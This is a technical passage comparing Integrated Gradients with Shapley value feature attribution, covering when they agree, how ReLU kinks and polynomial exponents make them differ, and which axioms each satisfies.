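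Averaging an order with its reverse does not match IG for a product of three features. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the feature that moves last gets all the credit. The order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse average to 1/2 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 1/2 for $x_3$, whereas IG gives 1/3 to each. The Shapley value still agrees with IG because it averages over all six orders, and each feature moves last in two of them.

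Feng and colleagues prove in 2022 that the methods agree on a product of any number of distinct features. Consider the credit to feature $j$ in a product of $n$ features. On the diagonal, every other feature $i$ has the value $(1 - \alpha)x'_i + \alpha x_i$. Multiplying out these sums gives one term for each coalition $S$ of the other features: the product of the input values in $S$ and the baseline values outside it. If $S$ has $k$ members, the term carries the factor $\alpha^k (1 - \alpha)^{n-1-k}$, and

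$$\int_0^1 \alpha^k (1 - \alpha)^{n-1-k}\, d\alpha = \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!}.$$

The right-hand side is that coalition's weight in the Shapley value, so integrating along the diagonal averages over the corners of the box with the same weights.

The firm's full problem has three features, since the exchange rate also rises, from 1 to 1.5. The amount increases by 1, so its Shapley credit is the weighted average of price times exchange rate. That product is 1 if neither has changed, 12 if only the price has, 1.5 if only the rate has and 18 if both have. With weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, the average is about 8.6, which is also the IG attribution. This agreement can greatly reduce computation. Sun and Sundararajan give an algorithm that computes an attribution for a product of $n$ features in a number of steps proportional to $n^2$, whereas calculating the Shapley value directly requires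 the output at all $2^n$ corners.

Both methods attribute a sum of functions by adding up the attributions for each, so their agreement on products extends to sums of products. Adding any functions of a single feature preserves this agreement. The methods therefore agree on a model with terms such as $3x_1 x_2$, $-x_2 x_4 x_5$ and $\sin(x_3)$, but they may disagree on one with $x_1 x_2^2$, because that term uses the same feature twice within an interaction.

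### Agreement everywhere and agreement at one input

Feng and colleagues write that there are probably many other cases of agreement. Sun and Sundararajan had proved the result for products eleven years earlier. They also proved that, conversely, if the two methods agree for every baseline and input, and the function's mixed derivatives are continuous, then the function must be a sum of one-feature functions and products of distinct features.

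For two features, the proof starts from the fact that $U = L$ must hold in every rectangle. When a rectangle is cut into four equal quarters, its diagonal runs through the lower-left and upper-right quarters. Each of these is also a rectangle, so its two triangles contain equal amounts of interaction. Subtracting these triangles from $U$ and $L$ leaves the upper-left and lower-right quarters, which must therefore contain equal amounts. Repeating the argument in neighbouring rectangles extends the equality from block to block across the plane. Because the blocks can be arbitrarily small, $f_{12}$ must have the same value everywhere.

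In Friedman's artificial function, the term $7x_3^2$ depends only on $x_3$, so every path gives that feature the same credit for it. The term $15(x_4 + 0.4)(x_5 - 0.6)(x_6 + 0.2)$ is a strong interaction of three features, but integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide its credit identically because it expands into products of distinct features. The remaining terms, $4\sin(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ and $5\sin(\pi(x_7 + 0.1)x_8)$, have mixed derivatives that vary from point to point, so the two methods divide their credit differently for some baselines and inputs.

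Agreement at a single baseline and input is much easier. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, rescale every feature to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. They prove that the methods then agree on any product that applies the same function to each feature, such as $\exp(x_1)\exp(x_2)$. With two features, the rectangle becomes a square, and swapping the features leaves the function unchanged. The upper triangle is then a mirror image of the lower one, so $U = L$ even though the interaction is far from constant. For $\exp(x_1)\exp(x_2)$, each feature gets about 3.19, half of the total.

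This agreement can disappear when the input changes. The function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ is also symmetric, and from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ both methods give 4 to each feature. At the input $(5, 1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi report IG attributions of 180 and 36 and Shapley values of 170 and 46. The features on their own account for 125 and 1, which leaves a joint effect of 90. The Shapley value splits this equally, while IG gives 55 to $x_1$ and 35 to $x_2$.

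### Why neural networks fall outside the safe class

A ReLU unit, the building block of many neural networks, applies ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into regions and is linear in each. Torop and colleagues note that its mixed derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere. Its features can still interact, however, and different paths can still give them different credit.

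It is a mistake to ignore the boundaries between regions, where the slopes jump. For example, as the input moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the output of $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ stays at 0 until $2x_1 + x_2$ reaches 2 and then rises. The boundary, or kink, is the line from $(1, 0)$ to $(1/2, 1)$. As $x_2$ crosses it from below, the slope with respect to $x_1$ jumps from 0 to 2. The effect of $x_1$ therefore depends on $x_2$, and this interaction occurs only at the kink.

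The gap formula still works if one adds up the jumps. Each vertical line with $x_1$ between 1/2 and 1 crosses the kink once and contributes a jump of 2. The kink meets the diagonal at $x_1 = 2/3$. It is above the diagonal from $x_1 = 1/2$ to $2/3$, so $U = 2 \times 1/6 = 1/3$, and below it from $2/3$ to 1, so $L = 2 \times 1/3 = 2/3$. The gap for $x_1$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1/3 - 2/3) = -1/6$.

On the straight path, the unit stays off until $\alpha = 2/3$. Over the last third, its slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 2 and 1, so IG gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. Neither feature can switch the unit on alone, so whichever changes second gets the full output of 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2.

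When all features start at 0 and end at 1, IG always divides the output of a single ReLU unit in proportion to its weights, so it divides the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - c)$ 2 to 1. The Shapley value's division also depends on the threshold $c$, which the weighted sum must exceed for the output to be positive. The next table lists the credits at four thresholds, with the same baseline and input.

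| Threshold $c$ | Rise in output | IG credit to $x_1$, $x_2$ | Shapley credit to $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4/3, 2/3 | 3/2, 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 3/2 | 1, 1/2 | 1, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

At a threshold of 0, the kink only touches the corner of the square, so the unit is linear on every path. At 1, $x_1$ alone can switch the unit on but $x_2$ alone cannot, so the Shapley value gives $x_1$ more credit than IG does. At 2, IG gives $x_1$ more. At 1.5, the diagonal happens to cut the kink in half, so the methods agree even though the features interact.

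Researchers who want to measure interactions in ReLU networks have to smooth the kinks first. In *Explaining Explanations* (2020), Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, the function $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The *H-Sets* study of image classifiers uses another smooth approximation because it gave less noisy explanations. For the unit with threshold 2, the interaction is concentrated on the kink, a line with no area. SoftPlus spreads it into a ridge where the mixed derivative peaks at $\beta/2$. As $\beta$ grows, the ridge becomes taller and narrower, and its volume within the square approaches 1, the joint effect.

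The measured interaction at a point depends on the amount of smoothing. Torop and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on a toy function whose mixed derivative was 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around the origin. Their method, which smooths the network's output, gave a value close to the average of 2.5 at all but the weakest smoothing. SoftPlus, which smooths each unit, came close to 2.5 only over a narrow range of $\beta$. The gap between IG and the Shapley value does not depend on smoothing, because $U$ and $L$ depend only on the slopes along the diagonal and the edges.

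The same problem can arise in networks with smooth units. If a unit applies a function $g$ to the sum $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, its mixed derivative is $w_1 w_2\, g''$, where $g''$ is the second derivative of $g$. This is constant only if $g$ is a polynomial of degree two or less, so it varies for the usual S-shaped functions.

A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of its units, so its gap is the same weighted sum of their gaps, which can cancel. Feng and colleagues point out that $\max(x_1, x_2)$ arises naturally in ReLU networks, and it takes only one ReLU unit to build, since $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The maximum and minimum add up to $x_1 + x_2$, which has no gap, so their gaps are equal and opposite. At the input $(1, 3)$, the Shapley value gives $x_1$ 0.5 less than IG does for the minimum and 0.5 more for the maximum.

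## Many features: one diagonal and n! orderings

With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. With $n$ features, they are opposite corners of an $n$-dimensional box, which has $2^n$ corners, one for each coalition. An edge path runs from the baseline to the input along $n$ edges, changing one feature from its baseline value to its input value along each edge. There are $n!$ edge paths, one for each order of the features. IG still follows only the diagonal through the inside of the box, which meets no corners except the baseline and the input.

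A box with three features has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 edge paths. Feature 1 changes along four of the edges, one for each coalition of the other two features. The change in output along each of these edges is what feature 1 adds to that coalition, and feature 1's Shapley value is a weighted average of the four changes. For $n$ features, Hama and colleagues count $n 2^{n-1}$ such changes that the Shapley values depend on, or $2^{n-1}$ for each feature.

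The weights are largest for edges at the start and end of the orderings. With ten features, each feature moves along 512 edges. The edges on which it moves first and last each have a weight of 1/10. An edge on which four of the other nine features have already moved has a weight of 1/1,260, because 126 coalitions of that size share a total weight of 1/10.

### What each method costs

Ten features have 3,628,800 orderings, but the edge paths share corners, so an exact calculation needs the model's output at only 1,024 points. Sundararajan and colleagues cite $n!$ when they argue that the Shapley value takes too much computation for deep networks, and give the example of an image with 100 × 100 pixels, where $n$ is 10,000. The number of corners, $2^n$, is a fairer measure of the computation needed, but it leads to the same conclusion, because $2^{10,000}$ still has 3,011 digits, compared with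 35,660 for $10,000!$.

A program can instead draw some orderings at random and average over those. Each ordering takes $n$ calls to the model, since every switch creates a new input. For the image, one ordering takes 10,000 calls and yields one sample of each pixel's effect. A hundred orderings would take a million calls. Sundararajan and colleagues report that IG takes 20 to 300 gradient calls for all the pixels together.

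This saving comes more from the gradient than from the straight line. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's gradient, finds the slopes for all $n$ features in one pass, which takes a few times as much computation as a plain call. Hama and colleagues also give a version of IG for functions without a gradient, which changes one feature at a time by a small amount from each point on the diagonal. With 50 points and 10,000 pixels, this version would need about 500,000 calls, the same number as 50 sampled orderings would need.

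With few features, the advantage disappears. The exact Shapley value for 8 features takes 256 calls, which is within IG's usual range, while 20 features take more than a million. Some models also have a structure that makes exact values fast to compute, such as the sums of products for which Sun and Sundararajan gave an algorithm. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that, for a general model, the computation needed for an exact Shapley value still grows exponentially with the number of features, even with speedups.

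### The rule for a single polynomial term

The two-feature gap formula compares the interaction on either side of the diagonal. In a box with three or more dimensions, the diagonal does not separate two sides, so the formula does not apply. The two methods can still be compared on polynomials, because each uses a simple rule to divide the credit for a single term among the features.

Write $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$ for the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input, and consider the term

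$$T = c\,\Delta_1^{m_1} \Delta_2^{m_2} \cdots \Delta_n^{m_n}.$$

Let $M$ be the sum of the exponents in the term and $k$ the number of features with a positive exponent.

At stage $\alpha$ of the straight path, every $\Delta_j$ has shrunk to $\alpha \Delta_j$. Differentiating with respect to feature $i$ brings down a factor $m_i$ and lowers the total exponent from $M$ to $M - 1$. After multiplication by the change $\Delta_i$, the slope is $m_i\, \alpha^{M-1}\, T$, so

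$$\mathrm{IG}_i = m_i\, T \int_0^1 \alpha^{M-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{m_i}{M}\, T .$$

The Shapley value needs no integral. If any of the $k$ features is still at its baseline, its $\Delta$ is zero and so is the whole term. In every ordering, the term therefore stays at zero until the last of the $k$ features switches, and that feature gets all of $T$. Each of them comes last in the same proportion of orderings, so

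$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k}\, T .$$

IG divides a term among its features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state both rules, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) had already given the IG rule.

With ten features, the difference can be large. For $x_1^{10} x_2 x_3 \cdots x_{10}$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the exponents add up to 19, so IG gives 10/19, or about 0.53, to $x_1$ and 1/19, or about 0.05, to each of the other nine. The Shapley value gives 1/10 to every feature. IG gives $x_1$ more than five times its Shapley credit and the others about half of theirs. As with $x_1 x_2^2$, the IG credits follow the output's sensitivity to percentage changes, while the Shapley credits reflect only that every feature must be present.

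Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme example, $\Delta_1^{100} \Delta_2$ with both changes equal to 2. IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the output, $2^{101}$, while the Shapley value gives half to each feature. They call the equal division "naive" given the function's structure and find IG's division "equitable".

That judgement depends on how the model's designer records the feature. Suppose the model received $z = \Delta_1^{100}$ as its first feature instead of $\Delta_1$. The output would be the same, but the term would be $z \Delta_2$, with two equal exponents, so IG would give half to each feature. The Shapley value gives half in both cases because it uses only the outputs with each feature switched on or off, and recording the feature on another scale does not change those outputs.

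### Adding up the terms

A Taylor series writes a function as a sum of such terms, with coefficients from the function's derivatives at the baseline. Since both methods attribute a sum term by term, the gap for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i - \mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_T \left( \frac{1}{k_T} - \frac{m_{i,T}}{M_T} \right) T ,$$

where the sum runs over all terms that contain feature $i$.

The gap comes entirely from terms with unequal exponents. A term with only one feature adds nothing, since both fractions are 1. A term whose $k$ features all have the same exponent $m$, such as $\Delta_1 \Delta_2 \Delta_3$ or $\Delta_1^2 \Delta_2^2$, also adds nothing, because $m/(km) = 1/k$.

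The cube of a sum, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, is a convenient check. With a baseline of zero and the input $(5, 1)$, its mixed terms are $3x_1^2 x_2 = 75$ and $3x_1 x_2^2 = 15$. IG divides the 75 into 50 and 25, and the 15 into 5 and 10, while the Shapley value divides both in half. IG's total for $x_1$ is therefore 10 higher than the Shapley value, and its total for $x_2$ is 10 lower, which matches the figures from Sundararajan and Najmi. At the input $(1, 1)$, both mixed terms equal 3. IG gives $x_1$ the larger share of one and $x_2$ the larger share of the other, so the differences from the Shapley value cancel.

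The series also explains why moving the baseline left the gap for $x_1 x_2^2$ unchanged at 1/6. From the baseline $(10, 10)$, the change in output is

$$100\Delta_1 + 200\Delta_2 + 10\Delta_2^2 + 20\Delta_1\Delta_2 + \Delta_1\Delta_2^2 .$$

At $(11, 11)$ this expression equals 331. Only the last term has unequal exponents, and it contributes 1. The methods divide the other 330 identically.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of expansion to compare IG and the Shapley value with twelve other methods. One of its examples is a face-recognition term in which eye has an exponent of 2 and nose and mouth each have an exponent of 1. Under the rules above, IG gives half of this term to eye and a quarter each to nose and mouth, while the Shapley value gives a third to each feature.

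Deng and colleagues also propose three principles for a faithful attribution. A feature should receive all of its own effect, credit for an interaction should go only to the features involved in it, and those features should together receive all of that credit. IG and the Shapley value satisfy all three principles, while several other methods do not. The principles do not determine which of the two to use, because they do not specify how credit for an interaction should be divided among the features involved.

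The formula for the gap requires the Taylor series to converge over the whole box. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state that it does for every analytic function, but $1/(1 + x^2)$ is a counterexample, since its series around 0 diverges once $x$ exceeds 1. Networks have the same problem, because a ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink. If SoftPlus replaces the ReLU, the series for a sharply bent unit converges only about as far as the location of the kink.

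Polynomials that approximate the function and its gradient over the whole box avoid this difficulty. As the approximation improves, the polynomial's attributions approach the function's under both methods, so the two rules determine the credits for every smooth function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the IG result to ReLU networks. They prove that the IG attributions for a SoftPlus version of a network approach those for the network itself as the SoftPlus becomes sharper, provided the straight path does not run along a kink.

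### The Shapley value as an integral along the diagonal

If every exponent in a term were 1, IG's share $m_i/M$ would be $1/k$, which is the Shapley share. This is an instance of a theorem that Guillermo Owen proved in 1972 and that *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses to compute Shapley values. Suppose that each feature $j$ takes its input value with probability $t_j$, independently of the others, and otherwise keeps its baseline value. The expected output is

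$$g(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Big[ \prod_{j \in S} t_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - t_j) \Big]\, v(S).$$

This function is the multilinear extension of the game. By Owen's theorem,

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_i}(t, t, \dots, t)\, dt .$$

The right-hand side is the IG formula for $g$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. The Shapley value is therefore also an integral along a diagonal, but it uses $g$ instead of the model. The two functions are equal at every corner of the box. Between the corners, $g$ interpolates using only products of distinct features, while the model's values depend on training.

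For $x_1 x_2^2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the interpolation is $g = t_1 t_2$, since squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it. IG applied to $t_1 t_2$ gives each feature 1/2, which is its Shapley value for $x_1 x_2^2$. IG applied to the original function gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$.

Halfway along the IG path, every feature is midway between its baseline and its input value, whereas halfway through the Shapley process, each feature has an independent, even chance of having switched completely. A model that is linear in each feature separately gives the same average output in both cases, which is why the methods agree on sums of products of distinct features.

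Owen's formula suggests another way to sample, which is to draw a value of $t$ between 0 and 1 and then include each of the other features in the coalition with probability $t$. The formula does not by itself reduce the computation needed for an exact answer, since $g$ depends on the outputs at all $2^n$ corners.

### Minimum, maximum and the ranks between them

For the minimum of many features, the gap between IG and the Shapley value is nearly as large as the whole output. Suppose the baseline is zero and the features are all positive and different. As with two ingredients, IG gives the entire output to the smallest feature, while each edge path gives it to the feature that switches last.

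Each feature is last in $1/n$ of the orderings, so its Shapley value is $1/n$ of the minimum. With ten features, the smallest receives 100% of the credit under IG and 10% under the Shapley value.

For the maximum function, the Shapley credits depend on the sizes of the features. With the input $(1, 2, 3)$ and a baseline of zeros, the third feature is the largest all along the straight path, so IG gives 3 to $x_3$ and 0 to both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

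One can find the Shapley values by slicing the output into levels, as *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) does in a study of attribution for topological data analysis. A coalition reaches a level if at least one member's value is above that level.

- Any of the three features can raise the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/3 of this unit.
- Only $x_2$ and $x_3$ can raise it from 1 to 2, so each gets 1/2.
- Only $x_3$ can raise it from 2 to 3, and it gets the whole unit.

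The totals are 1/3 for $x_1$, 5/6 for $x_2$ and 11/6 for $x_3$, which add up to 3. Cost-sharing theorists know this rule from charging aircraft for a runway, where the largest aircraft determines the length. Every aircraft pays an equal share of the first stretch, and only the larger ones share the cost of the rest.

*LandscapeSHAP* proves a more general formula for the $k$-th largest of a set of values. If at least $k$ features exceed a level, they share the credit for that level equally. Otherwise, no feature gets credit for it. The formula also gives the credits for the minimum and the second-largest value. The next table lists the results for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in that order.

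| Function | Output at (1, 2, 3) | IG credits | Shapley credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Second largest | 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 1/3, 5/6, 5/6 |
| Maximum | 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 1/3, 5/6, 11/6 |

For the second-largest value, IG gives $x_3$ no credit, although the output would fall from 2 to 1 without it. The three functions add up to $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, for which the methods must give the same credits, and the credits in each column do add up to 1, 2 and 3. The methods differ by large amounts on the separate functions, but these differences cancel in the sum.

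### From whole features to small steps

Sundararajan and Najmi describe how to get from the Shapley value to IG. They divide each feature's move from baseline to input into $m$ equal steps and treat every step as a separate player. Each ordering of the $nm$ steps is a staircase path through a grid inside the box. Averaging a step's contribution over all orderings gives its Shapley value, and adding up the values of a feature's steps gives the feature's credit. With $m = 1$, this is the ordinary Shapley value. As $m$ grows, the credits approach those of IG if the function is smooth.

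The function $x_1 x_2^2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ shows how this happens. Each step of $x_1$ raises it by $1/m$ and so adds $x_2^2/m$ to the output, where $x_2$ has its value at that moment. In a random ordering, the number $j$ of $x_2$'s steps that come before a given step of $x_1$ is equally likely to be $0, 1, \dots, m$. The average of $x_2^2$ is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m+1} \sum_{j=0}^{m} \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^2 = \frac{2m+1}{6m}.$$

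Since $x_1$ takes $m$ steps of size $1/m$, this average is also its total credit. The credit is 1/2 at $m = 1$, 5/12 at $m = 2$ and 0.35 at $m = 10$. It exceeds IG's 1/3 by $1/(6m)$, so doubling the number of steps halves the difference.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) proves the limit for interactions with continuous derivatives and uses the same example with a separate term $x_3$ added. It reports a credit of 0.333 for $x_1$ at $m = 50$. The exact value is 101/300, or about 0.337, so convergence is slightly slower than the reported value suggests.

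The staircases approach the diagonal for the same reason that a long series of coin tosses comes out close to half heads. If there are two features with one step each, then halfway through the ordering one feature has completed its move and the other has not started. With 50 steps each, both features have typically completed 45% to 55% of their moves by then. With 5,000 steps each, the range narrows to 49.5–50.5%.

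The minimum of two ingredients at $(1, 3)$ has a kink, but it follows the same pattern. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to $x_2$, the more plentiful ingredient. This credit falls to 1/3 with two steps per feature and 1/4 with three, and approaches IG's value of zero as the number of steps grows. A staircase gives credit to $x_2$ only while it is the scarcer ingredient, and with small steps this happens only near the start.

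This calculation takes many more calls than IG. Three features with ten steps each make 30 players, which can form more than a billion coalitions. Belahcen and Mussard reduce the work by noting that the output depends only on how many steps each feature has taken, so the outputs at $11^3 = 1{,}331$ grid points are enough. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of features. IG obtains the limit directly from gradients along one line.

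The limit depends on smoothness. As Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) point out in *OperatorSHAP*, if the output is constant except for jumps, as when a model outputs only whether a score exceeds a threshold, IG gives zero to every feature. But the Shapley value of the steps still adds up to the full change in output, however small the steps are.

Small players arise naturally in the neural operators that Stiller and colleagues study. These models take in a whole field, such as the air speed around an object, recorded at any number of grid points. If each grid point is a player, halving the spacing on a line doubles the number of players, and the ordinary Shapley values change with the grid. The team therefore uses the Aumann-Shapley value, which assigns credit to regions of the field. They compared it with ordinary Shapley values for a model of the Burgers equation, a simplified equation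 of fluid flow, on grids of 32 and 128 points. After rescaling for the number of players, the Shapley values were closer to the Aumann-Shapley value on the finer grid.

IG divides credit exactly for a game in which features are added in ever smaller fractions, while the ordinary Shapley value does so for a game in which each feature is added whole. IG therefore approximates the ordinary Shapley value only to the extent that credit happens to be divided the same way in both games.

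Liu and colleagues judged IG by the game with whole features. Belahcen and Mussard use the game with small steps as their standard and conclude that the Shapley value's equal split of $x_1 x_2^2$ has a "permanent, irreducible bias". The ground truth in their test, 1/3 and 2/3, comes from integrating along the diagonal, so IG matches it by definition.

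## Misattribution: is the straight path's answer wrong?

The claim that IG misattributes credit rests on a short argument:

1. IG uses a single path from baseline to input.
2. When the interaction is unbalanced around that path, IG's credits differ from the Shapley value.
3. The Shapley value is the correct credit.
4. Therefore, IG gives features incorrect credit.

The first two premises are true, as $x_1 x_2^2$ and the minimum of two ingredients show. The dispute is whether the Shapley value gives the correct credit.

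The usual argument that the straight path's answer is wrong rests on a theorem from Shapley's 1953 paper. It states that only one rule for dividing the proceeds of a game satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy property. But the theorem is about games in which each player either takes part or stays out. Applying it to features means switching each one fully on or off, and the theorem doesn't justify that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when features can take intermediate values, infinitely many methods satisfy the same four conditions, and IG is one of them.

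### Axioms that both methods satisfy

Researchers call such conditions axioms. Schut and colleagues list eight that IG and the Shapley value both satisfy. Besides completeness, they are:

- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets no credit.
- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the credits for each model.
- Symmetry: two features get equal credit if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same baseline value and the same input value.
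- Sensitivity: if only one feature differs between baseline and input, and the output differs too, that feature gets some credit.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same credits.
- Non-decreasing positivity: if moving features from baseline towards input never lowers the output, no feature gets negative credit.
- Affine scale invariance: switching a feature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the credits unchanged.

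These axioms rule out many methods, but IG and the Shapley value both satisfy all eight. Schut and colleagues also prove that a family of methods between the two satisfies them. An argument for either IG or the Shapley value therefore needs a property that the other lacks.

### A near tie

IG's credits for the minimum of two ingredients switch abruptly, which is a reason to doubt them. With the second ingredient fixed at 1, increasing the first from 0.9 to 1.1 raises its Shapley credit from 0.45 to 0.5 but cuts its IG credit from 0.9 to 0.

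This violates an axiom called demand monotonicity. If the output never falls when a feature rises, giving that feature a higher input value, with all else unchanged, should not reduce its credit. The Shapley value always satisfies this axiom. In any ordering, a feature's credit is the output just after its switch minus the output just before. Only the output after the switch depends on the feature's input value, and it cannot fall as that value rises. IG can violate the axiom because a higher input value tilts the whole straight path, in this example into the region where the second ingredient is scarcer.

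*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses the function $|x_1 - x_2|$ to prove that such jumps do not shrink as the inputs get closer together. With a baseline of zero, the output is 0.01 at both $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1, 0.99)$. IG gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ the attributions $(-1, 1.01)$ at the first input and $(1, -0.99)$ at the second. The Shapley values are $(0, 0.01)$ and $(0.01, 0)$.

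The credits can jump like this only if the model has a kink. Lundstrom and colleagues also prove that if the rate at which the model's gradient changes is bounded, so is the rate at which the IG credits change. But smoothing does not restore demand monotonicity. The function $-\tfrac{1}{100}\log(e^{-100x_1} + e^{-100x_2})$ is a close, smooth approximation to the minimum and always rises with $x_1$, yet the IG credit for $x_1$ still falls from about 0.84 to 0.08 between the same two inputs.

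*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) treats continuity as an axiom: nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical attributions. It wrongly claims that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies continuity together with completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. Another method moves each feature from baseline to input in two equal steps and averages each feature's credit over all orderings of the steps. It also satisfies all five axioms, and it is continuous because it depends only on the model's outputs at a fixed grid of points between baseline and input. Yet for the minimum at $(1, 3)$ it gives the second ingredient 1/3, while the Shapley value gives it 1/2. Continuity is still a reason to distrust IG near a kink.

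How much the near tie matters depends on how the credits are used. For finding which ingredient limits production, IG gives the right answer at both inputs, since the scarce ingredient has changed. But the same kind of switch in credit could lead someone comparing two nearly identical loan applicants to conclude that the model treats them very differently, when their scores are almost equal.

### Rescaling a feature

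IG's credits also depend on the scale of a feature, as the term $\Delta_1^{100} \Delta_2$ showed. For example, the value of a square plot of land is $x_1 x_2^2$, where $x_1$ is the price per square metre and $x_2$ is the length of a side. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, IG gives 1/3 to the price and 2/3 to the side. If we record the plot's size as its area, $u = x_2^2$, the formula becomes $x_1 u$. The area also goes from 0 to 1, and IG now gives 1/2 to each feature. The plot, its price and its value are unchanged, but the credit for its size has dropped from 2/3 to 1/2. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 in both cases.

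This happens because squaring a feature bends the path. If price and area increase at the same rate, the path in terms of price and side is the curve $(\alpha, \sqrt{\alpha})$. IG's affine scale invariance does not apply here, because it covers only changes of unit and zero point, which keep a straight path straight.

The model with side length as its input is a different function from the model with area, so it may have different credits. But people often choose between, say, income and the logarithm of income for convenience.

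### Splitting a feature

The Shapley value has a similar weakness when one feature is divided into several. Let the output be $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are a person's incomes from two jobs, so the model uses only their total. With a baseline of zero and the input $(5, 1)$, IG gives 180 and 36, and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. If the data instead list the first income as five payments of 1, the model has six interchangeable features, and the Shapley value gives each of them 36. The first job's total credit rises from 170 to 180, although the person earns the same from it.

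The same calculation works for any number of equal pieces, not just five. If $x_1$ is cut into $k$ equal pieces, $x_2$ is equally likely to come after $0, 1, \dots, k$ of them in a random ordering. When the pieces before it add up to $s$, $x_2$ adds $(s + 1)^3 - s^3 = 3s^2 + 3s + 1$ to the output. Averaging over its possible positions gives $x_2$ a Shapley credit of $33.5 + 12.5/k$.

| Pieces of $x_1$ | Shapley credit to all of $x_1$ | Shapley credit to $x_2$ | IG credit to all of $x_1$ | IG credit to $x_2$ |
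|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 46 | 180 | 36 |
| 2 | 176.25 | 39.75 | 180 | 36 |
| 5 | 180 | 36 | 180 | 36 |
| 10 | 181.25 | 34.75 | 180 | 36 |

Because the pieces move in step along the straight path, their total moves exactly as $x_1$ did, so IG does not change. This holds for any function of the total and the other features. IG also satisfies proportionality, an axiom requiring credits to be proportional to the input values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Here the ratio is 5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi write that for this function the IG results "appear a bit more principled".

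Proportionality is easiest to defend when the features are amounts of the same thing. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of investors whose joint return depends only on their total investment, where it seems fair to pay each in proportion to what they put in. They concede that the axiom looks less natural for machine-learning models and that its appeal depends on the application. If the first job is a single thing that a person either has or lacks, one can argue for treating it as one feature and accepting 170. But the Shapley value depends on that decision, just as IG depends on the choice of scale.

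### Why no method passes both tests

It would be convenient to have a method that satisfies both demand monotonicity, which IG fails in the near tie, and proportionality, which the Shapley value fails for the cube. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, ruled this out for cost sharing in the 1990s. (This is the economist Eric Friedman, not the author of *Function Trees*.) They considered methods that satisfy the dummy axiom and share a sum of cost functions by adding up the shares for each, and they tested these against four further axioms:

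- scale invariance;
- demand monotonicity;
- average cost pricing, which is the cost-sharing name for proportionality;
- an upper limit on each share when all goods are of the same kind.

Only three combinations of these axioms are possible. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity give the methods that average over orderings, and adding symmetry leaves only the Shapley-Shubik rule. Scale invariance and average cost pricing give the Aumann-Shapley rule, which IG comes from. Demand monotonicity and the upper limit give serial cost sharing.

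The paths show why demand monotonicity and proportionality conflict. Any method of this type is an average over paths on which no feature moves backwards. When $x_1 + x_2$ reaches some small total on each path, proportionality requires that $x_1$'s average share of that total equal $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$, calculated from the input values. Raising the input value of $x_1$ increases this share, so $x_1$ tends to reach any low level earlier. $x_2$ then more often arrives second and gets the credit for completing combinations that need both features. For some such combination, the credit to $x_1$ must fall, which violates demand monotonicity.

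Serial cost sharing gives a third answer. It raises all features at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its input value. For the cube at $(5, 1)$, both features rise to 1 together and get 4 each, then $x_1$ continues alone and gets the other 208. The result is 212 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, which is further from the Shapley value than IG is. The method's answer also depends on the units of measurement, which makes it a poor choice for features as different as age and income.

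### The uniqueness theorems and their repair

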